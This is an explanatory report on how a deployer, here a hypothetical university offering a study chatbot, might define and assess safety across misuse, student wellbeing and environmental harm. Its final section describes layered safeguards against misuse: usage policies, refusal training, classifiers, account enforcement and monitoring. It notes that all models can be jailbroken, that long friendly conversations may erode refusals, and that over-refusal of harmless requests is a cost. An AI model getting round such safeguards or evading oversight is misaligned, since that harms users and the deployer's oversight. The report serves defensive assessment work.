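# Defining safety for deployed AI tools: misuse, human wellbeing and the environment

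## What it means to call an AI tool safe

AI safety is the effort to prevent or reduce the harm that artificial intelligence systems cause. The term covers very different kinds of work. Some people study how a future system might escape human control. Others check whether a chatbot on sale today will help a fraudster write a convincing e-mail, or whether it makes lonely users lonelier. An organisation that wants to give such a tool to its staff, customers or students has to ask what could go wrong when those people use it, how bad that would be, and whether it is acceptable.

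Most chatbots run on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a vast amount of it. The developer builds the model, and the deployer offers it to users for a purpose. One company can do both, but often the deployer buys a model it had no part in making. For example, a hypothetical university plans to buy such a model and offer it to its 40,000 students as a study assistant chatbot. The university cannot look inside the model, but it decides who gets the tool, what they may use it for and what human help is available alongside it, and it can switch the tool off.

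### Harm, risk and intent

A harm is a setback to a person, a group, property or the natural environment, whether or not anyone intended it. A risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Suppose one user in 10,000 came to a particular harm each year, which would be four among 40,000 students. The project would probably end if those four were in hospital after following bad advice about medicines, but four badly formatted bibliographies would not be worth discussing.

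Misuse is the deliberate use of a tool to do something harmful or forbidden, as when a student has the chatbot write abusive messages to a flatmate, or an essay that the course rules say she must write herself. An accident is a harm that nobody intended, such as the bad advice about medicines. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners, adds "inappropriate deployment". Here an organisation releases an immature system, or people misunderstand what the system can do, without anyone abusing it. The trouble often starts with a deployer or developer who took too little care over the tool's limits.

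Engineers also often use intent to distinguish safety from security. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define safety as the avoidance of unintended harmful outcomes and security as resilience against intentional attack. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which will no longer match if noise corrupts the text. A checksum doesn't protect against an attacker, who can alter the message and compute a new one. Detecting that requires cryptography and a secret key. Both methods aim to keep the message intact, but they use different techniques and usually come from different departments.

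AI blurs the line between safety and security. Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, describe small stickers on traffic signs that cause a self-driving car to misread a stop sign. The attack is deliberate, but it results in the kind of collision that safety engineers try to prevent. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counts malicious use as a safety matter. Lin and colleagues object that such broad usage makes it harder to match the remedy to the threat. That is a fair point about remedies, but a deployer still does better with the broad usage when listing its concerns, because the flatmate who receives the abusive messages is no better off if they count as a security problem.

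### A tool in a setting

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that the question of whether a model is safe mostly has no answer until someone specifies where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, the practice of tricking people by e-mail into opening a harmful link or file. A phishing e-mail may say only that a project deadline is close and that the recipient should open the attachment. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model never receives. To avoid writing any phishing e-mails, a model would have to refuse to write ordinary e-mails too. Similarly, nothing in a request for help with an equation shows whether the equation is part of a graded assignment.

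They allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them afterwards, so developers should train models to refuse to produce them. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues for a larger role for such measures and objects to blanket statements in either direction. It says some fixes belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the deployment, and that choosing well takes skill. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since neither thinks that work on the model alone is enough.

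*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes the same contrast as one between downstream and upstream work. Traditional engineers work downstream, assessing a self-driving car, for example, together with its roads, speed limits and weather. Research on the most capable general models is mostly upstream, where testers check whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, regardless of who will use it. The university could learn a good deal from upstream results about whether a model would explain bomb-making, but rather little about how it would affect first-year students in the week before exams.

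Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm "caused by the use of AI". He takes "use" to include the other software, the people and the politics around the tool, such as an organisation's temptation to rely on technology when it is short of staff. So a chatbot introduced while a university is cutting its counselling service is a different deployment from the same chatbot beside a well-staffed one. Habli also notes that deployers of general-purpose AI often lack the access to the model and its data that they would need to estimate the likelihood of harm accurately. A sound assessment therefore needs both the university's knowledge of its students and the developer's knowledge of the model.

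### The engineering definition

Safety engineers worked on trains, aircraft and power stations long before AI chatbots, and they use the word "safe" in a fairly settled way. Under the dominant definition, which Fearnley and Habli (2025) summarise in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, a system is safe when it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Applying this definition requires deciding how much risk is acceptable and which kinds of harm count.

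*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014) is the standard reference on acceptability, a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society. The public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard. ISO and IEC call this a misunderstanding and prefer the label "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

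An earlier edition, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), distinguished evaluating a risk from judging safety. Evaluating a risk means working out how probable and how bad the harm is, which is empirical science. Judging safety means deciding whether to tolerate that risk, and the answer depends on the society doing the judging. Better measurement helps with this judgement but cannot settle it. Habli adds two questions that a deployer must answer: unacceptable to whom, and given what else? The university's finance office, its counsellors and a student with a history of depression may answer differently about the same chatbot, so he wants affected people, or representatives they trust, to have a real part in the decision.

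In 1990, ISO/IEC defined harm as physical injury or damage to health or property, leaving out the environment. The next edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999), added environmental damage. The 2014 edition kept it and removed the word "physical" before "injury". The 2014 guide also applies to a product's whole life, from design and production through use to disposal. Environmental damage was therefore part of the engineering definition more than twenty years before universities began to think about chatbots. A deployer that treats its chatbot's carbon emissions and water use as a safety matter is applying that existing definition.

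Habli and McDermid class the environmental footprint of training and running models as an "upstream harm", along with poor working conditions for the people who label data. They say a model might pass as safe enough to use while its development raises serious ethical concerns. This separation between development and use is hard to maintain under ISO/IEC's whole-life approach. It looks weakest for the electricity and water that the students' requests consume, since these are part of using the tool.

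Traditional safety assessments did not cover mild loss of wellbeing. Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes, including mood, life satisfaction, relationships, and control over one's own beliefs and choices. Fearnley and Habli report that engineers have traditionally understood harm to health as injury, death and severe psychological damage, such as trauma or burnout. Wellbeing can decline without reaching that threshold. If a student becomes a little more isolated over a term because she talks to a chatbot in the evening instead of to her flatmates, a traditional assessment would record no injury.

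The older approach to safety is still useful, however. ISO/IEC require drafters of standards to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour. This is broader than the ordinary sense of misuse because it does not require bad intent. A distressed student who confides in a study assistant breaks no rule and means no harm, but any university could have predicted this use. ISO/IEC also rank the remedies: design changes come first, then guards, then information for the user. A line in the terms of use advising distressed students to seek support elsewhere is therefore the lowest-ranked kind of remedy.

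### Concept creep

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam called the gradual expansion in the meaning of words about harm "concept creep". One of his examples was "bullying", which researchers in the 1970s used for intentional, repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. The word later came to cover new kinds of cases, such as bullying among adults in offices and through online messages, which Haslam called horizontal creep. It also came to cover milder cases, such as unrepeated or unintentional acts, which he called vertical creep.

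Fearnley and Habli argue that since engineers and policymakers began to apply "safety" to AI, its meaning has broadened horizontally, to new kinds of harm, and vertically, to less severe harm. One horizontal example is a hiring system that unfairly disadvantages applicants of one race because it learned from biased data. Many people now call such a system unsafe, although it causes no physical injury or property damage. Another horizontal example is the fear that a future system might cause human extinction, which many would think of as the original AI safety concern. Their vertical example is a chatbot that leaves its users anxious or low without making them ill.

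Fearnley and Habli think the technology drove much of the expansion in what "safety" covers. AI tools hold personal conversations with millions of people, which a nuclear plant's control system does not. Concern for particular groups also matters, because an exchange that would not bother most users can seriously harm someone already vulnerable. Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion is progress.

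Their account depends on which definition is used as the baseline. Measured against the 1990 guide, including environmental damage would be horizontal creep, but by 1999 it was part of the definition. The fact that an older definition left something out is therefore a weak reason to leave it out now, though it is no reason to include it either.

### How wide should "safety" be?

The simplest definition of AI safety includes anything that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find this definition appealing but observe that it fits poorly with the field's habits of describing its goal in terms of future catastrophes and treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering.

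In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, made an influential case for defining safety broadly. They held that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer the critical questions, and called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a technology together with the people and institutions around it. They argued that if unchecked digital technology serves power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, then making AI safe has to include protecting those things. Fearnley and Habli recount that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked the government for an "expansive" definition in the same year. They also see a practical benefit in a broad definition. When "safety" could mean many things, developers and deployers have to explain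 which harms they considered and why they gave some more weight than others.

The best-known complaint that AI safety is defined too broadly came after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, where 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, remarked in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023) that the signatories had stretched safety from avoiding catastrophe to human rights and the UN's development goals, "pretty much all values under the sun". He was not simply defending a narrow definition, since he also hoped the change was an admission that talk of existential risk had been too restrictive. His colleague Brent Mittelstadt made the opposite complaint about the same summit, that it had defined safety too narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and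 terrorism, and had ignored a decade of work on the harms of existing systems.

Other critics fear that defining safety broadly will draw attention away from the worst risks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction, told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, that stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to lend fairly are different problems and deserve different names. Albergotti agrees, and asks readers to imagine that the US workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He also worries that people trying to prevent bioweapons will become associated with quarrels over the ethnic mix in AI-generated pictures.

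A more technical objection is that engineers cannot test for some of these harms. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and colleagues, 2025) would extend safety to psychological harm, partly because of what happened with social media. It would leave out systemic harms, including the ways AI can reinforce existing injustice, because current safety methods face intractable practical problems there. An investigator can trace how a misread stop sign led to a crash, but nobody has a comparable method for showing how much one university's chatbot weakened public trust in expertise.

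In a reply that Albergotti prints, Nelson says that academic researchers and the trust-and-safety teams at technology companies used a broad definition from the start, so the people narrowing it are changing the word's meaning. Albergotti says instead that a small group worried about catastrophe had the term more or less to itself for a decade. Both accounts may be accurate about different groups of people. Defenders of the broad definition can fairly say that a harm still exists even if nobody has a method to test for it, and Fearnley and Habli accept that a definition confined to the traditional categories could miss many of the real effects of advanced systems.

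Advocates of a narrow definition reply that a harm can be left out of "safety" and still be taken seriously. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* confines the term to technical means of preventing large-scale harm, but says in the same passage that technical means alone cannot deal with mass surveillance or the strengthening of authoritarian governments. Some people who share the broad camp's worries also argue for restraint in using the term. The Conversation's article *Bletchley declaration* calls for more attention to discrimination, unemployment and the environmental damage from data centres, but warns that "safety" as the overarching theme could make political choices look like technical problems for experts in industry and government.

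Habli and McDermid look for a workable definition of safety between the extremes. They set out five possible scopes, which the table lists from narrowest to widest.

| Scope | What it counts | An example that it brings in |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Physical and psychological harm to people, physical damage to property and the environment | A self-driving car misreads a stop sign and crashes |
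| Refined | Also wider harms, such as unfairness, that end in one of those outcomes | Health screening works less well for patients with dark skin |
| Direct causation | Also wider harms that directly cause those outcomes | A clinical tool weakens trust in doctors' judgement |
| Comprehensive | Also wider harms that contribute indirectly | Fake news from a generative system erodes confidence in regulators |
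| Broad | All ethical, legal, social, political and economic harms in their own right | A sentencing system makes racially biased recommendations |

They find the traditional scope too narrow and suspect that the broad one would overwhelm current methods. They lean towards the comprehensive scope, but leave open whether it might already cover the sentencing system. Its appeal is that it limits safety to a few outcomes while allowing for many causes. If the university's chatbot gives poorer help to students who write in a second language, that is unfair in itself and the university should deal with it. On this view, it becomes a safety matter when it contributes to something like a student's breakdown.

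### From "safety" to "security" in Britain

The British government has since officially narrowed the meaning of "safety". When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, its remit ranged from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that it would be renamed the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was handling through other programmes. He did not mention users' wellbeing or environmental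 impact.

This is roughly the division of labour the narrow camp wants. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who helped write its 2023 call for an expansive definition, told reporters that he was "deeply concerned". Kyle insisted that the AI Security Institute's work would not change. In a statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he described its priorities as the ones it had "always focussed on", which is hard to reconcile with Sunak's remit. He also used "security" slightly differently from Lin and colleagues, because he included the possibility that the models themselves might be dangerous without an attacker. Other governments have kept the older name. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* records that the British institute agreed a partnership with the Australian AI Safety Institute in May 2026.

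### A working definition for a deployer

A university has to decide what to check before 40,000 people get the tool, which doesn't require a definition of safety that everyone accepts. Some objections to a broad definition matter less for this purpose than others. The concern about dilution applies to research budgets and public agencies; a university that looks into loneliness takes nothing away from work on bioweapons. The complaint about "all values under the sun" applies much less to a short list than to an open-ended one. The serious objection is that some harms can't be tested, and it applies mainly to systemic effects, the slow changes in behaviour, markets or institutions that follow from many uses together. A deployer can investigate misuse, wellbeing and environmental impact, even if the measurements turn out to be rough.

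Under the resulting working definition, a deployment is safe when the deployer has examined the risks of misuse, harm to wellbeing and harm to the environment, judged each risk acceptable, and given its reasons. Each risk must be acceptable on its own, so a chatbot's resistance to every attempt at abuse does not make up for making its users lonelier. The deployer must give reasons because acceptability is a value judgement, and students, counsellors or a regulator can only dispute it if they can see how the university reached it. The definition is stricter than the engineers' in one respect, because a university that checked nothing would not have deployed its chatbot safely even if the chatbot happened to do no damage.

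## Listing who and what a deployment could harm

Before the university can judge any risk, it needs to list the harms its chatbot might cause and who would suffer each one, because nobody will test for a harm that isn't on the list. The list also has to be specific to this deployment, since a list of every harm AI could cause would be far too long and mostly irrelevant to a study assistant.

The university in the example expects 24,000 of its 40,000 students to use the chatbot in a typical week, each sending 25 prompts, or messages, in conversations of five prompts. This makes 600,000 prompts and 120,000 conversations a week, and 24 million prompts over a 40-week academic year. These figures are invented, and a real university could replace them with its own after a short pilot. The volume affects what belongs on the list, because even a failure that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would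 occur about twelve times a week.

### Whose harms count, and for how long

A deployment can harm people who don't use it. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms*, reviewed 172 papers and frameworks about harm from algorithms and urged practitioners to look beyond "user" harms. In the example, the non-users include the 16,000 students who don't open the chatbot in a typical week. Lecturers mark some of their essays alongside essays that the chatbot improved, and have to work out who wrote what. The flatmate who receives abusive messages and the friend who has lost a study partner to the chatbot may never have used it either. If the university drew up its inventory from user surveys and support requests, it would miss most of these people, because they have no reason to submit either.

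A deployment could also harm people who live far from the campus. In their research review, *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026) draw attention to data workers, who label text, moderate content and rate models' answers. The work is often insecure and badly paid, and women and people in the Global South do a disproportionate share of it. According to the review, data centres are also often in regions with scarce water or unusually carbon-intensive electricity, where they compete with residents for water and power.

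These harms belong on the list even though a university has no say over a labelling contractor's wages and accounts for a tiny part of any data centre's load. Those are fair reasons to give the harms less weight, or to deal with them by questioning the supplier before signing a contract. But if the list omits them, nobody will ask the supplier about them.

The inventory also needs time spans, because different harms appear at different times. The developer's data workers did much of their work before the university signed anything. Cheating can start in the first week of term. A student may take months to become dependent on the chatbot, and may not discover until her first job that she never learned to write an argument without it. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) found in *The AI Risk Repository* that 62% of the risks in published lists arise after deployment and only 13% before it,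 while the rest span both periods or have no clear timing. A deployer that copies this emphasis will pay little attention to what happened before it bought the tool. A workable compromise is to count prompts over the academic year, follow effects on students for the length of a degree, and follow environmental effects over the life of the hardware.

### What the published lists leave out

A list of possible harms can start from existing work. Slattery and colleagues collected 74 documents that list or classify AI risks and extracted 1,725 entries from them. They sorted the entries into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and failures of the AI system itself. The domains divide into 24 subdomains. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*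 gives short definitions of these subdomains that a university committee could use without much training.

None of the 74 documents covers all 24 subdomains, and the median document covers eight. Only 38% mention environmental harm, and only 33% mention overreliance, the subdomain that includes emotional dependence on a chatbot. If the university copied one of these lists at random, it would probably miss the chatbot's water use, and it would be slightly more likely to miss students' emotional dependence on the chatbot.

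Slattery and colleagues based their domains on a later version of a list by researchers mostly at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In the original, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) set out 21 risks in six groups. Five cover discrimination and toxicity, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use, and the dangers of human-like conversation. The sixth combines automation, unequal access and environmental harm. They finished the work in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and parts of it are now dated. Their 2022 version still listed overreliance on human-like systems as anticipated but not yet observed, though it listed environmental harm from running the models as observed.

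Weidinger and colleagues included a group for environmental harms, but they covered only the risks of operating a model. They left out the working conditions of data annotators and the supply chains behind the hardware, and mentioned the environmental impact of training only briefly. A university that copied their six groups would therefore overlook much of AI's environmental harm.

Shelby and colleagues organised their list around social relations. Their five themes are:

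- representational harms, where a system reinforces demeaning beliefs about a group;
- allocative harms, where it withholds jobs, loans or other resources;
- quality-of-service harms, where it works worse for some people than for others;
- interpersonal harms, which include damage to health, privacy and a person's sense of control;
- societal harms, which include environmental damage and the exploitation of labour.

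Quality of service is a useful heading for a university because it would cover unequal help for second-language writers. The list covers misuse less fully. It includes harassment and stalking, but Slattery and colleagues found nothing in it on cyberattacks or weapons.

A developer's list can have different gaps. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) sets out five dimensions: physical, psychological, economic and societal impacts, and impacts on individual autonomy. The psychological and autonomy dimensions cover much of what this report calls wellbeing, but there is no environmental dimension. Someone could file a town's water shortage under societal impacts, which include effects on communities and shared systems, but nothing in the list would remind them to consider it. Anthropic describes the dimensions as a baseline that can be expanded.

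These gaps are common. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) propose nine types of harm in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, including harm to autonomy, psychological harm and environmental harm, and compare their list with eight others. By their reading, five of the eight omit the environment. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, counts psychological harm but not environmental harm, while the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, counts environmental harm but not psychological harm. If the university copied either list, it would leave out one of its three concerns.

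Many lists also had a narrower purpose. Ai2's *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models* describes 26 of them, and only the entries for two lists from Weidinger's group mention environmental harm. Several of the others come from developers who needed categories for testing a model's answers. The three categories in the main safety checks for Meta's Llama 2, for instance, were criminal activities, hateful and harmful activities, and unqualified advice. These categories are sensible for deciding what a model should refuse to write, but they can miss harm to a student who is growing isolated, because that student may never ask the chatbot for anything it should refuse.

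The MIT list is therefore the fullest checklist, and Slattery and colleagues recommend using it as one in design reviews. It still needs pruning, because one of its subdomains is competition between AI developers, which the university can do nothing about. It also needs additions. Slattery and colleagues excluded lists written for a single sector, so lecturers, counsellors and students will have to supply any risks peculiar to education. Slattery and colleagues also have not tested whether outsiders would sort risks into the categories consistently, and there is some reason to doubt it. They record environmental harm in a 2023 list by EPIC, an American privacy group, but Abercrombie and colleagues record none in EPIC's list. The two teams may have read different documents or interpreted the same one differently.

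### From a list to a judgement

A list of harms does not show which ones matter most, and ten trivial entries under one heading do not outweigh a single grave one under another. Slattery and colleagues did not record likelihood or severity, and Shelby and colleagues warn against using their categories to add up how harmful a system is overall.

Anthropic considers seven factors for each dimension: likelihood, scale, affected populations, duration, causality, technology contribution and the feasibility of mitigation. It does not define them, so a deployer has to work out what they mean for its own case. For example, a student might spend evenings talking to the chatbot instead of being with other people. The likelihood of this is unknown until somebody measures it. The scale could be large, since 24,000 students use the tool each week, and the most affected population may be first-years who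 have not yet made friends. The duration could be a few weeks or a whole degree.

Causality is harder to establish, because the chatbot may make students lonely, or lonely students may use it more. Technology contribution presumably means how much this tool adds to the existing effects of social media and other chatbots. Mitigation might involve changing how the chatbot responds to long personal conversations, or a step unrelated to software, such as paying for more social events.

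The abusive messages differ greatly on the same factors. Their cause is clear, the victim can complain, and the university already has disciplinary rules. That makes the messages easier to deal with, though not necessarily less serious. Ranking harms by how easily someone could prove them would always put cheating and abuse at the top and loneliness near the bottom.

### Three levels of effect

Most published lists sort harms by type, but Luna Carmeno and colleagues sort them by where they arise. They took a three-level scheme that other researchers had devised for greenhouse gas emissions and extended it to water, materials, land, biodiversity and other pollution, and then to human wellbeing.

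Computing-related effects come from building and running the system. They include the electricity and water used for training a model and for inference, which is running the trained model to answer requests. They also include the effects of mining materials for hardware, manufacturing it and disposing of it, and the treatment of data workers and of communities near mines and data centres. Application-level effects are the immediate results of a particular use, such as a student getting good or bad advice. Systemic effects are changes that build up slowly from many uses.

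The boundary between application-level and systemic effects is not sharp. If one student skips her study group because the chatbot has already explained the lecture, that is an application-level effect. If study groups stop meeting because half their members have stopped coming, the effect has become systemic, because students who never used the chatbot lose their groups too.

Luna Carmeno and colleagues apply the scheme to wellbeing and the environment. The table below adds a column for misuse and fills in the nine cells for the university's chatbot.

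| Level | Misuse | Wellbeing | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing-related | A student resells access through an automated script, and the university pays for the computing | Data workers read disturbing text for low pay; residents near a data centre compete with it for water and power | Electricity, carbon and water for 24 million prompts, plus a share of the training and the hardware |
| Application-level | A student writes abusive messages to a flatmate, or hands in an essay that the chatbot wrote | A distressed student gets flattery or bad advice; another gives up company for the chatbot | Small changes in printing, travel and the use of campus buildings, in either direction |
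| Systemic | Cheating becomes normal, and lecturers stop trusting honest work | Study groups fade; the university cuts tutoring or counselling because the chatbot is there | Students carry heavy use into their working lives; cheaper prompts encourage the university to use more of them |

A full inventory would run to several pages, include a column for privacy and name the people who would bear each harm. Some harms fit two cells. The flatmate's distress, for example, is a loss of wellbeing, but it appears under misuse because the university would prevent it by stopping the misuse. Listing each harm exactly once matters more than agreeing on its cell.

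The table's most useful cells are the ones that are hard to fill. A committee drawn from the IT department would probably fill in the application-level misuse entries in a few minutes but might never consider the counselling budget. Cutting counselling would also be the university's own decision, with the chatbot only as an excuse.

### Why "82% positive" is a poor guide

After filling in the table, the university might check the research literature to see which cells deserve worry. Luna Carmeno and colleagues selected 523 studies about the environment and 768 about wellbeing from 6,655 records. They classed each study as positive, neutral or negative according to the balance of effects it reported. Of the environmental studies, 82% were positive and 8% negative, while 44% of the wellbeing studies were positive and 46% negative.

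The 82% is a share of studies, and each study counts once however large the effect it describes. It therefore doesn't show that AI is probably good for the environment, and Luna Carmeno and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. Suppose nine studies each find that a factory used AI to save a tonne of carbon dioxide, and a tenth finds that a data centre emitted 100 tonnes. Then 90% of the studies would report a benefit, even though emissions had risen by 91 tonnes overall.

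Researchers' choice of what to study raises the headline figure further. Some 58% of the environmental studies looked at particular applications, often ones designed to help the environment, such as smart electricity grids. Of these application-level studies, 92% were positive, compared with 69% of computing-related studies and 53% of systemic ones. Only 11% of the environmental studies examined systemic effects. If each level had supplied a third of the studies, with the same results, the headline figure would have been 71%. Luna Carmeno and colleagues found no studies that explicitly assessed whether AI reinforces high-emission industries such as fossil fuels.

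Even the computing-related figure gives too positive a picture. Those studies usually consider AI's environmental harm, but many also report ways to make AI more efficient, which helps explain why so many counted as positive. Efficiency does not guarantee lower consumption. When each prompt uses fewer resources, people may send more prompts or companies may build larger models, and the extra use can cancel the saving. Economists call this a rebound effect, and it is one of the main subjects of the neglected systemic studies.

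Unlike a smart grid, a study assistant isn't meant to save energy, so the most relevant evidence is on the environmental impact of computing. That literature is also narrow. Energy and carbon dioxide account for 72% of the environmental sample, while fewer than 5% of the studies address water.

The even split on wellbeing needs similar caution because it averages over very different subjects. Studies of income and health were more often positive, and studies of inequality and social cohesion more often negative. On subjective wellbeing, meaning how people feel about their own lives, 46% were positive and 41% negative, but many of these studies tested tools designed to make people feel better. More than half of the wellbeing literature is conceptual argument that doesn't measure effects. Only 1% of it concerns the computing-related level, so there is almost no research on the data workers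 in the table's top row. Where a cell has few studies, the university has reason to look harder at it, or at least to admit that the risk is unknown.

### What would happen without the chatbot

Every entry in the table still needs to be compared with the counterfactual, which is what would happen if the university did not deploy the tool. The campus would probably still have AI, because many students would go on using public chatbots on their phones.

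Suppose that 60% of the prompts would have gone to other chatbots with a similar footprint. The deployment would then add only 9.6 million prompts a year, because the other 14.4 million would have happened anyway. The university should keep both totals, using the 24 million to report how much computing its service uses and the 9.6 million to decide whether offering the service makes the environment worse off. An inventory that ignored what would have happened without the deployment would attribute the whole footprint to the decision to offer the service. It would probably also attribute all the benefits to that decision, although students who would have used another chatbot would have got much of the same help from it.

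For wellbeing, the answer can differ between students. One student who talks to the chatbot at two in the morning may have nobody else awake to talk to, while another may have flatmates in the kitchen. Even if their conversations are identical, only the second student loses company. Cutting counselling also changes the comparison, because the chatbot then replaces an appointment that somebody would otherwise have had.

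This reasoning is weak because any deployer can use it as an excuse. If every deployer says that people would have done the same thing with another tool, nobody takes responsibility for the harm. The claim can also be false. A chatbot with the university's name on it may attract students who had avoided such tools, or persuade them that its advice about medicines is sound. Even if a student could have used another product to write abuse, the university still supplied the one he used.

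The problem is harder for harms from training the model. The developer trained it before the university decided whether to buy it, so strictly speaking the purchase causes none of those harms. Refusing to buy it would not recover the electricity or improve the data workers' past conditions. But developers pay for the next model partly with the money they expect from customers, and a university with 40,000 students is a reasonably large customer. The university therefore has some influence on the decision to train the next model, though it is small and uncertain.

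The 60% in the example is a guess, and a real university should not rely on one. Before the launch, it can ask students which chatbots they use, how often, and whom they turn to when stuck or upset. It can also open the service to some departments before others and compare them. Both are much easier early. Once 24,000 students are using the chatbot every week, few will be able to say reliably what they would have done without it.

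## Checking protection against misuse

Misuse is the easiest of the university's three concerns to test, because a tester can send the chatbot a forbidden request and read the reply. Developers have a lot of practice at this and no longer expect any single protection to hold. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that the company doesn't rely on the model refusing, "because we know all models can be jailbroken", or made to break their own rules. Developers therefore combine several protections, so that one may catch what another misses.

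### The layers

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a fairly typical set of safeguards. It starts with a usage policy that defines misuse. Anthropic has outside specialists in subjects such as terrorism and child safety test its models with difficult prompts and look for gaps in the policy. In one such exercise before the 2024 US election, specialists examined when the Claude chatbot might give outdated information about voting. Anthropic responded with a safeguard outside the model, a banner that sent users to a reliable source.

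The next layer is training, in which the developer adjusts the model to refuse to write malicious code or plan a fraud, and to discuss sensitive subjects without treating every mention as a threat. This protection is part of the model, so every deployer who uses the model gets it.

A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories. During a conversation, each classifier checks users' messages and the model's replies for signs of a particular violation. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, and several can run at once. When one flags a conversation, the system can add instructions to steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply.

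Account enforcement means warning people who keep breaking the rules and, in severe cases, closing their accounts. Monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations. Klein gave the example of scanning a computer system for weaknesses, which may be honest security work or preparation for a break-in. His investigators often can't tell which it is from one prompt, so they read several prompts and answers together.

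A university that buys a model gets some of these layers from the developer and has to build the rest. The split depends on the contract, but it would probably look something like this.

| Layer | What the developer supplies | What the university must set up |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | General rules on weapons, fraud, child abuse and the like | Rules on assessed work, harassment and shared logins |
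| Training to refuse | Nearly all of it | Standing instructions that tell the model where it is working and for whom |
| Classifiers | Filters for the gravest categories | A check on which filters its contract includes, and any extra ones for local rules |
| Account enforcement | Action against the university's account | Individual logins, suspensions and a way to appeal |
| Monitoring | A search for patterns across many customers | Staff who read complaints and can pass them to the disciplinary office or to counsellors |

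Account enforcement is easy to overlook. If all 40,000 students reach the model through one university account, the developer may be unable to tell them apart, so it could act against one abusive student only by acting against the whole university. Protection also depends on what the contract covers. For example, Anthropic checks images uploaded to its own products against databases of known child abuse material, and a university that builds its own chat page on a bought model should ask whether that check still applies.

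The developer's layers of protection also enforce the developer's own rules. A chatbot that writes a complete essay on request probably breaks none of them, even if the course rules forbid the student to ask for one. The university has to write its own tests for this kind of misuse, and some of the remedies don't involve the chatbot, such as changing how the university sets and marks assignments.

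### Two error rates

Testers measure protection by sending the system a set of harmful requests and counting how many succeed. They need to define success carefully, because a reply can begin with a refusal and then help anyway, or can comply but provide nothing useful. At Anthropic, models grade the replies and people check the grades. The tests cover clear violations, ambiguous cases and long conversations. Long conversations are included because a model that declines a single blunt request may behave differently after many friendly messages.

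Testers measure the share of harmful requests that a chatbot fulfils and the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Both figures are needed because a chatbot could score a perfect zero on the first by refusing everything, or on the second by answering everything. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the company's tests of that model, covers the two kinds of request in adjacent sections. A deployer that receives only one figure should ask for the other.

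The two rates can look similarly small but produce very different numbers of errors, because harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose that 120 of the university's 120,000 weekly conversations, or one in 1,000, are attempts at misuse, and that the safeguards stop 95% of those attempts and wrongly refuse 1% of everything else. Each week, six attempts would succeed and the safeguards would refuse about 1,200 harmless conversations. Fewer than one refusal in ten would be a response to misuse, so a university that sent every refused student to the disciplinary office would mostly be accusing innocent people.

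Suppose the university can choose a stricter setting that stops 99% of attempts but refuses 3% of harmless conversations. About one attempt succeeds each week instead of six, while wrongful refusals rise to about 3,600. This means roughly 500 extra refusals for each extra attempt stopped. That many refusals might be justified to stop requests for help with a weapon, but certainly not to stop requests for rude poems about a lecturer. It therefore makes sense to report both rates for each kind of misuse and set the strictness separately for each, as far as the developer's controls allow.

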